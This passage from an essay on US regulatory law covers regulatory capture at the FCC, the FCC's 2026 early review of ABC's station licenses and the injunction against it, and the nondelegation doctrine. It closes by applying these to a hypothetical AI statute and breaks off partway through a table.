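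In 1966 the D.C. Circuit ordered a hearing and held that responsible representatives of the audience could take part. Judge Warren Burger, the future chief justice, wrote that the FCC could no longer assume that it alone always represented listeners adequately. The FCC held the hearing and in 1968 renewed the license for a full three years, over dissents by Cox and Johnson. When the case returned to Burger in 1969, he found that the FCC had treated the viewers as opponents who had to prove a case, when it should have required the station to show that renewal would serve the public. He called the agency's conduct "beyond repair", canceled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants. A nonprofit group ran the station from 1971 while others competed for the permanent license.

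The case reflects badly on the FCC, which sided with the station both times. But it shows that a profitable company could lose its license under the "public interest" standard once people outside the industry had a way to invoke it. The challengers needed money, recordings and several years of legal work, and few of the viewers who followed their example in the 1970s got as far. The foreword to Krasnow and Longley's *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation* (1973) calls citizens' groups "a latecomer" to a field where the industry had many powerful friends.

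### How much capture this proves

When an industry benefits from regulation, critics often infer that it controlled the agency. But Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that someone alleging capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused the change. Moss made a similar objection to Hazlett in his co-authored study of the 1927 Act.

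Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or replaced.

*Carter Mountain* probably fails Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the FCC had a convincing reason to think that viewers would lose out. The limits on cable in large cities come much closer to meeting it. Broadcasters sought those limits, which kept a new competitor small. When the FCC finally studied the economics, it found that the public would do better without them, which is what Carpenter and Moss mean by strong capture. The private conversations about pay cable also hint at capture, though the judges could not trace their effect. None of this shows that an industry had captured the whole FCC, which in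 the same years applied the fairness doctrine to cigarette advertising and won *Red Lion* against the broadcasters.

### Capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take seriously, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that capture would produce weak regulation or none, or rules that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. In the cable case, by contrast, the industry wanted more regulation of its rivals. The interviews can suggest where to look for capture, but they record what experts fear, and Carpenter and Moss would not accept them as proof that it has happened.

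A detailed statute is one possible defense against capture, but industries can influence details too. Stigler describes how railroads fought the first long-distance trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana adopted a precise rule that limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. OpenAI likewise urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves under the EU's AI Act, as TIME reported the following year. The final Act regulated such models separately and put extra duties on the most powerful ones, so the company's lobbying did not settle the outcome.

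Detailed rules can also favor large companies without anyone intending it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples, drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both may have made people safer, but they imposed costs that big firms could bear more easily, and many small banks left the business after Dodd-Frank. A long list of required tests and documents for AI models could have the same effect on small developers.

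The cable dispute allows a fairly direct comparison between a vague mandate and a specific statute. When the FCC repealed its cable limits in 1980, a part of the Commerce Department wanted it to require cable companies to get a station's consent before retransmitting its programs. The FCC refused, and in *Malrite* the court agreed that the detailed royalty system in the 1976 copyright law ruled out such a requirement. With only "public interest" to apply, the FCC could have imposed one. Because the statute prevented this, broadcasters went to Congress, where journalists and rival companies could at least see the proposed text, and in 1992 Congress gave stations the right to demand consent. The disadvantage of a specific statute is that a bad provision usually stays until Congress acts again, whereas the FCC could repeal its own cable limits.

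An open-ended mandate on AI would therefore probably raise the risk of capture after enactment, and a detailed one would raise it during drafting. The seriousness of the first risk depends on the agency's powers. The FCC's view of the public interest mattered so much to stations because the agency could keep competitors out. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. There are safety reasons for licensing, but combining it with an undefined public interest test would let established developers argue, as the broadcasters did, that a newcomer would harm the public. Established developers would have much less to gain from capture if the mandate imposed duties on them but gave no one the power to exclude newcomers.

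It also matters who has the right to object. Until 1966, viewers had to rely on the FCC or a rival station to make their case. If only developers can challenge an AI regulator's decisions, the regulator will mostly hear that it has been too strict.

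## The FCC's early review of ABC's licenses in 2026

On April 27, 2026, President Donald Trump told ABC to fire the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel for remarks about him and the first lady, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The next day the FCC ordered the eight television stations that ABC owns to apply for license renewal within 30 days, although their licenses had between two and a half and just over five years left. In November a federal judge stopped the review, finding that ABC would probably prove the FCC was punishing it for its programs. The dispute shows which legal limits work, and how quickly, when an agency uses an undefined mandate against a particular company.

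### The order

The FCC's *Order* (2026) is three paragraphs long. The head of the Media Bureau's Video Division issued it, so the commissioners did not vote. He used a rule that lets the FCC demand an early application when it regards one as "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation".

The investigation was about employment at Disney, ABC's owner. In March 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote to Disney about reports that it had considered race and sex in hiring, promotion and pay as part of its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. The FCC sent formal questions that June and more in February 2026, and Disney answered the second set a week before the order. The FCC said it also wanted to check that the stations had been meeting their "public interest obligations more broadly".

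According to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the FCC had not demanded an early renewal for more than fifty years until the day before this order, and had never demanded renewals from a group of network-owned stations all at once. The stations applied on May 28. WABC-TV in New York said in its *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* that it was applying under protest and that the FCC could get any information in the application by other means.

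Six groups or individuals filed petitions against renewal. More than 150,000 people sent short comments, most of them supporting the stations, though the stations had run commercials asking viewers to do this.

### Carr's case

In September, government lawyers argued in the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) that a station gets free, exclusive use of a valuable and limited frequency, and that Congress requires it to serve the public interest in return. This is the public trustee idea that Fowler attacked in 1981.

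The lawyers had considerable legal support to cite. The D.C. Circuit held in 1988 that renewing a license does not serve the public interest if the station has intentionally discriminated in employment. The lawyers also quoted *Red Lion* and *NBC* for the point that refusing a license on public interest grounds "is not a denial of free speech". Carr said he was open-minded and would follow the facts. ABC's stations could stay on the air during the review and any appeal.

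This is a strong argument that the FCC may investigate discrimination at a television station, but a much weaker explanation of why it needed eight early renewal applications. The government said Disney had failed to provide documents about its stations and others in the company. But FCC staff did not send Disney's lawyers their eleven-page account of what was wrong with its answers until May 15, seventeen days after the order. The *NBC* decision had also made an exception for decisions based on applicants' political views, and ABC was accusing the FCC of something very similar.

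### News distortion

The FCC's lawyers listed avoiding news distortion among the duties that come with a license. The policy dates from the late 1960s, when viewers complained that networks were staging or slanting the news. In 1969 the FCC considered a CBS documentary, *Hunger in America*, which had shown a dying baby as a victim of starvation. The baby had in fact been born prematurely. The FCC called slanting the news a "heinous act against the public interest", but it did not want to decide whose account of an event was true, so it made the offense very hard to prove.

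A news distortion complaint has to show that someone deliberately distorted the news about a significant event, and that the station's owners or managers were involved or knew about it. It also needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as a memo or testimony from an employee who was told to slant a story. Comparing the program with the facts is not enough. Mistakes and expressions of opinion don't count, and the FCC has very rarely found a violation.

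The FCC developed its policy against news distortion through individual decisions under the public interest standard, whereas its rule against broadcast hoaxes appears in its published regulations, with a definition. Soon after he became chairman in January 2025, Carr revived several complaints that his predecessor had dismissed, including one about how CBS had edited an interview with Kamala Harris and another about how ABC had moderated a presidential debate.

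Kimmel's jokes would be a poor fit for this policy, since they were comedy and opinion. But an FCC chairman can pressure a station without proving distortion. In September 2025, Carr objected to Kimmel's on-air remarks after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr told an interviewer, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and said there would be more work for the FCC if the companies did not act. Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation argues that even well-meaning officials cannot judge the quality of journalism without letting politics affect them. The FCC had a similar worry in 1969, and its strict conditions protect stations from an adverse finding but not from an inquiry.

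### What ABC did under review

On July 16, 2026, ABC and NBC chose not to broadcast Trump's evening address live. No FCC rule required them to carry it. During the speech, Trump said their decision "should mean a revocation of their licenses". Carr then said that the FCC would consider ABC's decision in its review of the stations.

The review began with hiring and grew to include a network's choice of what to show on a Thursday evening. That choice was outside the discrimination inquiry, but the FCC had reason to examine it under the public interest standard, which in the FCC's view covers everything a station does. Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reports that Carr thinks the standard rules out programming decisions he considers biased against the president.

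ABC's lawyers said the network had already begun to change its decisions. It streamed the July address online, which it ordinarily would not do. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) lists two more examples. ABC put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, on YouTube instead of television, and the talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates in the months before the fall elections.

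ABC needed to show harm, so it had reason to stress these effects, and the FCC's lawyers called them minimal and self-inflicted. It is hard to know what ABC would have done without the review. Still, the examples involve particular programs and an important election. One would expect such caution from a company whose most valuable stations were awaiting a decision, and it meant that the FCC had influenced what viewers saw without ruling on anything.

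### The injunction

ABC, Disney and the stations sued on August 18 in the federal district court in Washington, claiming retaliation under the First Amendment. They had to show that ABC's speech was protected, that the FCC had acted in a way that would deter a speaker of "ordinary firmness", and that it would not have done so without the retaliatory motive. ABC relied on a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not use state power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression".

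The FCC's lawyers answered that Disney, with revenue of more than $94 billion a year, was unlikely to be frightened by a renewal form. They also attributed the order to Disney's lack of cooperation with the discrimination inquiry.

Judge Loren AliKhan granted a preliminary injunction on November 25. She found that the threat of losing a license was "existential" and enough to deter a broadcaster. In assessing the motive, she relied heavily on Trump's and Carr's public statements. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". According to NPR, she also found that Disney had responded to every query in the diversity investigation. Commander reported in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (2026) that she thought it "no coincidence"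 that the FCC's order came the day after Trump's attack on Kimmel.

An FCC spokesperson called the ruling "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that Carr said the FCC would appeal. The article places AliKhan on the D.C. Circuit, but she is a district judge. The difference could decide the appeal, because Congress sent challenges to FCC licensing decisions straight to the D.C. Circuit, and only after a final order. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit held that nobody may avoid this requirement by suing earlier in a district court. The Supreme Court has since allowed some early suits where the agency's proceeding is itself the injury. ABC argued that a retaliatory review is one of these cases, citing recent rulings that let organizations sue the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over retaliatory investigations. The FCC replied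 that the law in those cases, unlike its own, does not send such disputes directly to an appeals court.

This seems to be the FCC's best argument. If it succeeds, ABC would have to wait for a final order before a court could consider most of its objections, and the FCC could take a long time to issue one.

### Which limit stopped the review

The FCC used the phrase "public interest" as a reason to look beyond discrimination and then as a reason to add the July address, so the phrase did not restrain the agency.

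The Communications Act protected ABC mainly against losing its licenses outright. Under the 1996 test, the FCC must hold a full hearing on specified issues before it can refuse renewal, and the old license stays in force until the courts have finished. ABC was therefore in little danger of going off the air soon. But these safeguards also make the process long, which was what ABC feared. It argued that the Act did not allow the FCC to grant renewals this early, so the review could only continue or end badly for ABC. The FCC maintained that it would grant the applications if the stations met the test.

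The rules on reasoned decisions did not help in the meantime, because courts normally apply them to final decisions and the FCC had not made one. Otherwise, under *Chenery* and *State Farm*, a court could have asked why the FCC needed the applications and whether its explanation fitted the evidence, and the three paragraphs of April 28 would have looked inadequate.

Politicians and former officials objected too, but the review continued. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said in August that "the FCC scares me right now", and a bipartisan group of former commissioners and senior staff called the review "an assault on free speech disguised as regulatory process".

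Judge AliKhan stopped the review on First Amendment grounds, at least for now. She accepted that the FCC may enforce the law as it sees fit, but held that it may not punish broadcasters "for disfavored speech". She did not need to decide what the public interest requires or whether Disney had discriminated. A retaliation claim depends on the official's motive, so ABC could bring one even though the FCC was using a power it plainly has. In the 1930s, under the same "public interest" wording, courts let the FRC close stations over what their owners had broadcast, but the courts' view of free speech has changed since then.

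This protection has some large gaps. The evidence of motive was unusually good because Trump and Carr had repeatedly stated their motive in public. A quieter chairman could have sent the same order, cited the same investigation and left ABC with little more than suspicion. The First Amendment would also have done little to help ABC if the FCC had singled it out for a reason unrelated to speech, such as helping a competitor.

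The injunction also depended on a company being willing to sue. In December 2024 Disney had paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit against ABC News, although many outside lawyers thought Disney would have won. Disney had a new chief executive by the time it sued the FCC. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, said the ruling showed that the agency was "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged". That is true when the challenger has Disney's money, but the owner of one small station might well have given in. The injunction came three weeks after the election, too late for the interviews that *The View* had decided not to do.

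### Commissioners and the president

Judges have deferred to the FCC on the public interest partly because they assumed it was applying its own knowledge of broadcasting. AliKhan's findings suggest that in this case the agency was acting on the president's wishes.

In its complaint, ABC cited Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's June 29, 2026 decision on the president's power to dismiss members of the FTC. Gorsuch used the FCC's threats over Kimmel as an example of what a powerful agency might do to a company that the president's party dislikes.

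Under the law that created the FTC, a president may remove a commissioner only for specified causes. The Communications Act has no such clause. So whatever *Slaughter* means for other agencies, FCC commissioners' protection from removal has always depended on custom and on what courts were willing to infer. If a president can dismiss any commissioner who reads "public interest" differently, the president in effect decides what the term means.

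Protection from removal would probably not have prevented the ABC review, however. Carr appears to have agreed with the president, and there is no sign that he acted out of fear for his job. Such protection matters more for dissenters like Gomez, who told Disney in May that it faced "a sustained, coordinated campaign of censorship and control" and was still in office to praise the ruling in November. But she couldn't stop the review, because two of the five seats were empty, Trump had nominated both of her colleagues, and the April order had not needed a vote.

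### Defining the standard or abolishing it

After the commission's November meeting, Gomez called for a defined public interest standard, as Coats reported in *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (2026). The FCC has tried to define the phrase more precisely before, with the fourteen elements of 1960 and the percentages of the 1970s, but later commissioners dropped the percentages. Congress would have to write any definition that a future chairman could not drop.

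A good definition of "public interest" might have kept the July address out of ABC's review. It probably would not have prevented the April order, because almost any definition would let the FCC consider whether a station had violated anti-discrimination law.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued for abolishing the standard instead. Officials would then have to name a specific rule that a station had broken, and could no longer treat a network's editorial decisions as a licensing question. But an investigation under a specific rule can also be a pretext, and a ban on discrimination could easily remain after the standard was abolished. Abolition would also remove a standard that viewers have relied on. Those who challenged WLBT in the 1960s would have had a much harder time getting their complaints heard without it.

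Changing the FCC's rule on early renewals would be a narrower reform and might do more than either. That rule, which few people had thought about for half a century, allowed the FCC to threaten all eight stations at once. Congress could repeal it, or require a vote of the commissioners and a written finding that no other method of investigation would work. With such a reform in place, ABC would have faced more questions about its hiring, but its licenses would not have come up for renewal until the end of their terms.

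On station ownership, the FCC has meanwhile been moving from fixed caps toward case-by-case review under the public interest standard. The main national cap has long been 39 percent of television households. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because a fixed cap can become outdated and some mergers above it may do no harm. But a company can check for itself whether it is under 39 percent. Under case-by-case review, it has to persuade the commissioners that its purchase serves the public, and if it also broadcasts news, it has a reason to avoid annoying them while it waits. As Coats noted in *Gomez* (2026), the injunction came only weeks before another FCC vote that relies on the same standard. A company seeking permission to merge is in a weaker position than ABC, which could keep broadcasting while it sued. A buyer that sues the FCC may have to wait years to complete its purchase.

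## What Congress must say when it delegates: the intelligible-principle test

Judge AliKhan stopped the ABC review on First Amendment grounds, so she did not need to decide whether Congress could give the FCC such a vague instruction. That question falls under the nondelegation doctrine. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted", and courts infer that Congress may not pass those powers on to anyone else, though no clause states this rule. Whittingham's *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* traces it to the Constitution's structure.

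Every statute leaves some decisions to the people who apply it, so judges need a way to distinguish carrying out a law from making one. Since 1928, courts have asked whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle".

### A tariff on barium dioxide

In 1922 Congress set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical. It also told the president to adjust tariffs that failed to equalize production costs in the United States and the main competing country. In 1924 President Calvin Coolidge found that the competing country was Germany and raised the tariff to six cents. An importer objected to the increase, arguing that Congress had given away its power to tax.

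In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tariff increase. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress may delegate if it lays down "an intelligible principle" that the official must follow. He admitted that the exact difference in production costs might be hard to determine, but thought Congress's meaning was perfectly clear.

The tariff law contained much more than a principle. It listed factors for the president to consider, including wages, materials and wholesale prices. It capped any change at 50 percent of the original rate, the exact size of Coolidge's increase. Before a change, the Tariff Commission had to investigate, give public notice and hear the interested parties. Later judges kept using Taft's phrase but approved statutes with far fewer instructions and limits.

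### The two statutes that failed

The Supreme Court has struck down only two delegations to the executive branch for lack of guidance, both in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933.

One section of the National Industrial Recovery Act let the president ban interstate shipments of oil that companies had produced beyond the limits set by their states. Congress defined the subject narrowly and clearly but did not say when or why he should impose a ban. The Act's opening list of aims included both using the country's productive capacity as fully as possible and conserving its natural resources, and a ban might serve one at the expense of the other. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court found no policy or standard in the Act to guide or limit the president.

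The other section covered almost the whole economy. Trade associations could write "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and a code became law when the president approved it. He could also write one. Breaking a code was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 a day. The code for live poultry in the New York area set a 40-hour week and a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour, and it barred slaughterhouses from letting butchers choose individual chickens from a coop. A jury convicted the Schechter company and its operators of conspiracy and 18 other counts. Ten were for letting customers pick their chickens, and one was for selling an unfit chicken.

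In *Schechter Corp. v. United States* (1935), the government's lawyers argued to the Supreme Court that "fair competition" was at least as specific as "public interest", a phrase the Court had accepted for railroads in 1932 and for radio in *Nelson Brothers* (1933). All nine justices rejected the argument. "Unfair competition" had a limited meaning in the common law, mainly passing off one's goods as a rival's, and the codes went far beyond it. The only other guide was the Act's general aims of rehabilitating, correcting and expanding the economy, which could justify almost any rule. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, the only dissenter in *Panama Refining*, agreed with the Court this time and described the Act as "delegation running riot".

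### Why "public interest" survived

Neither phrase is precise, so the wording cannot explain the difference. The Recovery Act even let the president attach conditions to a code in the "public interest", and the Supreme Court still struck down the delegation. The Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on "unfair methods of competition" survived, and in 1928 the FRC had cited that phrase to show that its own mandate was definite enough.

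The surrounding law differed a great deal. Congress had told the FRC to allocate a limited number of frequencies, and the Court pointed to this in *Schechter* when it distinguished the Radio Act. The FRC and the Federal Trade Commission also had to hear evidence in particular cases and make findings that courts could review. The Recovery Act let private groups draft criminal law for whole industries without any comparable procedure. If Congress had swapped the phrases "public interest" and "fair competition" between the two acts, the Court would probably still have upheld the Radio Act and struck down the Recovery Act.

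In *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court turned this approach into a test. Congress had told the SEC to ensure that the corporate structures of utility companies did not "unfairly or inequitably distribute voting power" among investors. The Court held that Congress may use such terms if it clearly states the general policy, which agency will apply it, and the limits of that agency's power. People affected must also be able to ask a court whether the agency followed the policy.

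A phrase can therefore be acceptable in one setting but not another. The Supreme Court had accepted "public interest" as a guide for choosing broadcasters. In 1974, it considered fees that the FCC was charging cable companies under a statute that let agencies consider the "public policy or interest served". The Court interpreted the statute as limiting the fees to the value of what the companies received, because a broader reading would have raised doubts about whether Congress had handed over its power to tax.

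### An agency can't repair its own mandate

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court considered whether an agency can rescue a mandate that gives too little guidance to pass the intelligible-principle test by adopting a strict definition and promising to follow it.

The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Ozone seems to do some harm at any concentration, so the EPA had to decide how much harm was acceptable. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had considered sensible factors, such as how severe and how certain the health effects were, but had no principle for deciding how much was too much. The court left the statute in place and sent the standards back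 so that the EPA could find a narrower reading that supplied one.

The D.C. Circuit had good reasons for preferring this remedy. An agency that binds itself to a definite standard is less likely to act arbitrarily, and courts can check its decisions against that standard. But the judges conceded that the remedy would not serve a third aim of the doctrine, to have Congress make the important choices.

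The Supreme Court reversed the decision without dissent on this point. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the constitutional question is whether the statute delegates legislative power, and that an agency's later restraint does not affect the answer. He called the idea that an agency could cure an unlimited delegation by declining some of the power "internally contradictory", because choosing which part of the power to use would itself be a legislative act.

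Scalia then upheld the statute as Congress had written it. He read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor weaker than necessary, and held that this was a sufficient intelligible principle. Congress did not have to say exactly how much pollution was too much. But Scalia wrote that Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader power. It needs to give little or no guidance to an agency defining "country elevators" for storing grain, but it must give "substantial guidance" on air standards that affect the entire national economy.

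Courts can still narrow a statute, as the Supreme Court did with the fees in 1974 and with the word "requisite" in *Whitman*. Such a ruling decides what Congress enacted, and the agency can't undo it. An agency can, however, drop a limit it created itself, as the FCC did in the 1980s with the percentages it had adopted in the 1970s for local and public affairs programs. A self-imposed limit can be very useful to the people an agency regulates, but they can object to its removal only on the grounds that the agency failed to explain itself or to give fair notice.

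### The universal service case

The most recent full treatment of the test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerns a different part of the FCC's work. Since 1996, companies that provide interstate phone service have had to pay into a fund for "universal service". The fund lowers poor households' phone bills, usually by $9.25 a month, and supports rural networks, connections for schools and libraries, and rural health care.

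Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue from interstate and international service to set the share of that revenue each company must pay. Companies can add the charge to their customers' bills. The share was 25.2 percent in the first quarter of 2022 and close to 37 percent by 2025. Congress had set no rate or maximum. A nonprofit called Consumers' Research argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress had delegated the power to tax without real limits.

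The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found that Congress had met both requirements of *American Power & Light*. It had stated a policy, that people who lack basic communications services should get the ones most Americans already have. It had also set boundaries, because the FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" for the programs. Kagan read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum, since a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people, she reasoned, would not be following instructions if he ordered 500 boxes of pizza.

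A ceiling of "sufficient" constrains the agency only if the statute also limits the size of the programs. Kagan wrote that Congress had done this by naming the beneficiaries and describing the services. A service must be affordable, essential to education, public health or public safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers. Congress called universal service an "evolving level" of services, which Kagan thought sensible because a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would soon be obsolete. The FCC can fund new services as long as they meet the same conditions.

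The statute also lets the FCC add principles necessary for "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". Consumers' Research said this allowed the agency to rewrite its own mandate. Kagan replied that any new principle must be consistent with the rest of the statute, and that "public interest" takes its meaning from a statute's purposes. The FCC could use the clause only to add to the restraints Congress had imposed on it. This fits *Whitman*, because Congress had provided enough guidance before the FCC added anything.

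Kagan refused to require a numerical cap. The Court had rejected a special rule for taxes in *J. W. Hampton* and again in 1989, and many financial regulators raise money under statutes that set no numerical limit. She also thought a cap could be meaningless, since a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy Consumers' Research without restraining the agency.

### Gorsuch's dissent

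Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, answered that even a $5 trillion cap would do some good, because members of Congress would have to defend it to voters and so would never enact it. In his view, the Court had never let an agency tax Americans unless Congress set a rate or, in a few unusual cases, a cap.

Gorsuch also accused the majority of rewriting the statute. Congress told the FCC to "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used, and Kagan treated these as conditions that every service must meet. For decades the FCC had said that it had to consider every criterion, but that a service didn't necessarily have to meet them all. Gorsuch's reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "consider". The majority's reading does make the statute tighter, and the FCC must now follow it. The majority also declined to rule on two provisions that let the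 FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for places like schools and libraries. Gorsuch took this as a sign that the majority doubted they would pass the intelligible-principle test.

The two sides disagreed about how much the programs had grown. Gorsuch compared 1998 with 2024 and found that spending had nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan started from 1999 and found that charges to companies had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her starting point is fairer, because some of the programs were barely running in 1998. But under *Whitman* the question is how much the statute would let an agency collect, and the agency's past moderation does not show that.

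### Private rule-makers

Consumers' Research also objected to the FCC's reliance on a private nonprofit company to run the fund and draft the quarterly projections. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) summarizes the doctrine as a ban on giving private parties governmental authority without supervision.

Two coal cases show how much power Congress can give private companies over their industry. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would govern. In 1940 it upheld a later law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

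Kagan found the universal service company closer to the second arrangement. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its projections, and the company may not make policy. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC approved the projections without real review. Kagan thought it was enough that they had no effect until the FCC approved them, however readily it did so. Requiring approval is a weak safeguard if the agency lacks the staff or knowledge to disagree. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

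The lower court had accepted neither objection by itself and had struck the system down because of the two delegations combined. Kagan rejected that reasoning too, because the rule against agencies legislating is separate from the rule against private parties governing, and a system that comes close to breaking both still hasn't broken either.

### The case for a stricter test

Gorsuch made his broader argument in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register with the authorities and let the attorney general "specify the applicability" of that requirement to the more than half a million people convicted before the law passed. Kagan and three other justices read this as an order to register those people as soon as feasible, and upheld the delegation. Alito provided the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority wanted to.

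In dissent, Gorsuch objected that the country's chief prosecutor could decide who had to obey a criminal law he also enforced. He would let Congress set a policy and leave others to fill in the details, make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds, or assign the executive tasks that are not legislative, for instance in foreign affairs. The law in *J. W. Hampton* fits the second category fairly well because it required the president to find a difference in costs, but a duty to act in the public interest doesn't fit comfortably into any of the three.

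The best argument for this view is that open-ended mandates let legislators avoid responsibility. A bill has to pass both chambers and go to the president, so a law usually needs broad support, and voters can see who backed it. When the mandate is open-ended, legislators can take credit for a popular goal and blame the agency for the burdens of pursuing it. The existing test does little to stop them. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the 2025 case of the same name, calls the test "remarkably lax".

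One difficulty is that early Congresses also delegated broadly. In 1790 Congress let officials grant patents for inventions they thought "sufficiently useful and important", and in 1794 it let the president impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required them. Gorsuch replies that such powers were not strictly legislative. It is also hard to separate policy from detail. The permitted amount of ozone affects how many people fall ill and how much industry has to spend, even though a number sounds like a detail. Scalia argued in 1989 that because some policy judgment must be left to the officials who apply a law, the dispute is only about how much Congress may leave to them, and judges have no good way to measure that.

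Gorsuch's position has lost support. Chief Justice John Roberts joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* but joined Kagan's opinion in 2025. On June 22, 2026, the Court declined without explanation to hear a company's challenge to an EPA program for phasing down refrigerants (Clark 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The refusal sets no precedent, but the Court passed up a chance to reconsider the test. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog suggests that the Court's interest is fading because nobody has found a workable replacement for the test and because the Court has already limited agencies in other ways.

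Justice Brett Kavanaugh made the second point in his 2025 concurrence. *Loper Bright* had ended judges' deference to agencies on what a statute means, and the Court had developed the major questions doctrine. Kavanaugh was more worried about broad delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss, because voters then have no elected official to blame. He suggested either letting the president remove those heads or applying a stricter test to what Congress delegates to the agencies. He tended to think the FCC was not independent in this sense, since no statute protects its commissioners from removal.

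### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), six justices used the doctrine to stop the EPA from relying on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity away from coal. Unlike nondelegation, which limits the power Congress may delegate, the major questions doctrine is a presumption about what Congress has delegated. Gorsuch points out that it therefore can't stop Congress from giving up its power in plain words.

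The U.S. Supreme Court justices split over the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that this word does not include tariffs, given its meaning and the rest of the statute (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding precedent. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (Levin, 2026) describes this three-way split, and The Regulatory Review, which published the essay, said the doctrine now "appears more tenuous".

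That may be too pessimistic about domestic regulation. The three dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and Kavanaugh had written in 2025 that the doctrine does not apply to foreign policy or national security. All six justices from that majority are still on the Court. An AI regulator that used a vague statute to order companies not to train new models should expect to face the doctrine. If the government presented the same order as a matter of national security, the outcome would be harder to predict.

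### A statute on AI

If Congress enacted only the sentence "The agency shall ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity," a court would first look for a general policy. Hardly anyone opposes that goal, but AI may both speed up medical research and put people out of work, and the agency would have no guidance on how to weigh one against the other. "Humanity" could mean only people alive today or include future generations, and "advanced AI" is undefined.

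The sentence's limits on the agency are even weaker. "Ensure" would cover bans, licenses, price controls, subsidies and perhaps government ownership. Because AI affects most of the economy, Congress must give substantial guidance under *Whitman*, and the sentence gives none. It is very hard to think of an order about AI that a court could confidently say the sentence forbids. "Public interest" survived in radio because judges could look to the rest of the Radio Act, but this sentence stands alone. It would probably fail the intelligible-principle test, although a prediction based on two cases from 1935 can't be certain. The agency could not save it by publishing careful guidelines.

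Congress could repair the sentence by adding clauses like these, most of which have models in the cases.

| Addition | Possible content | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce the risk that AI models help cause mass deaths or shut down essential services such as power and water | Equalizing production costs, in the 1922 tariff law |
| Subject | Models that match human specialists at listed dangerous tasks, such as designing pathogens | The conditions for universal service |
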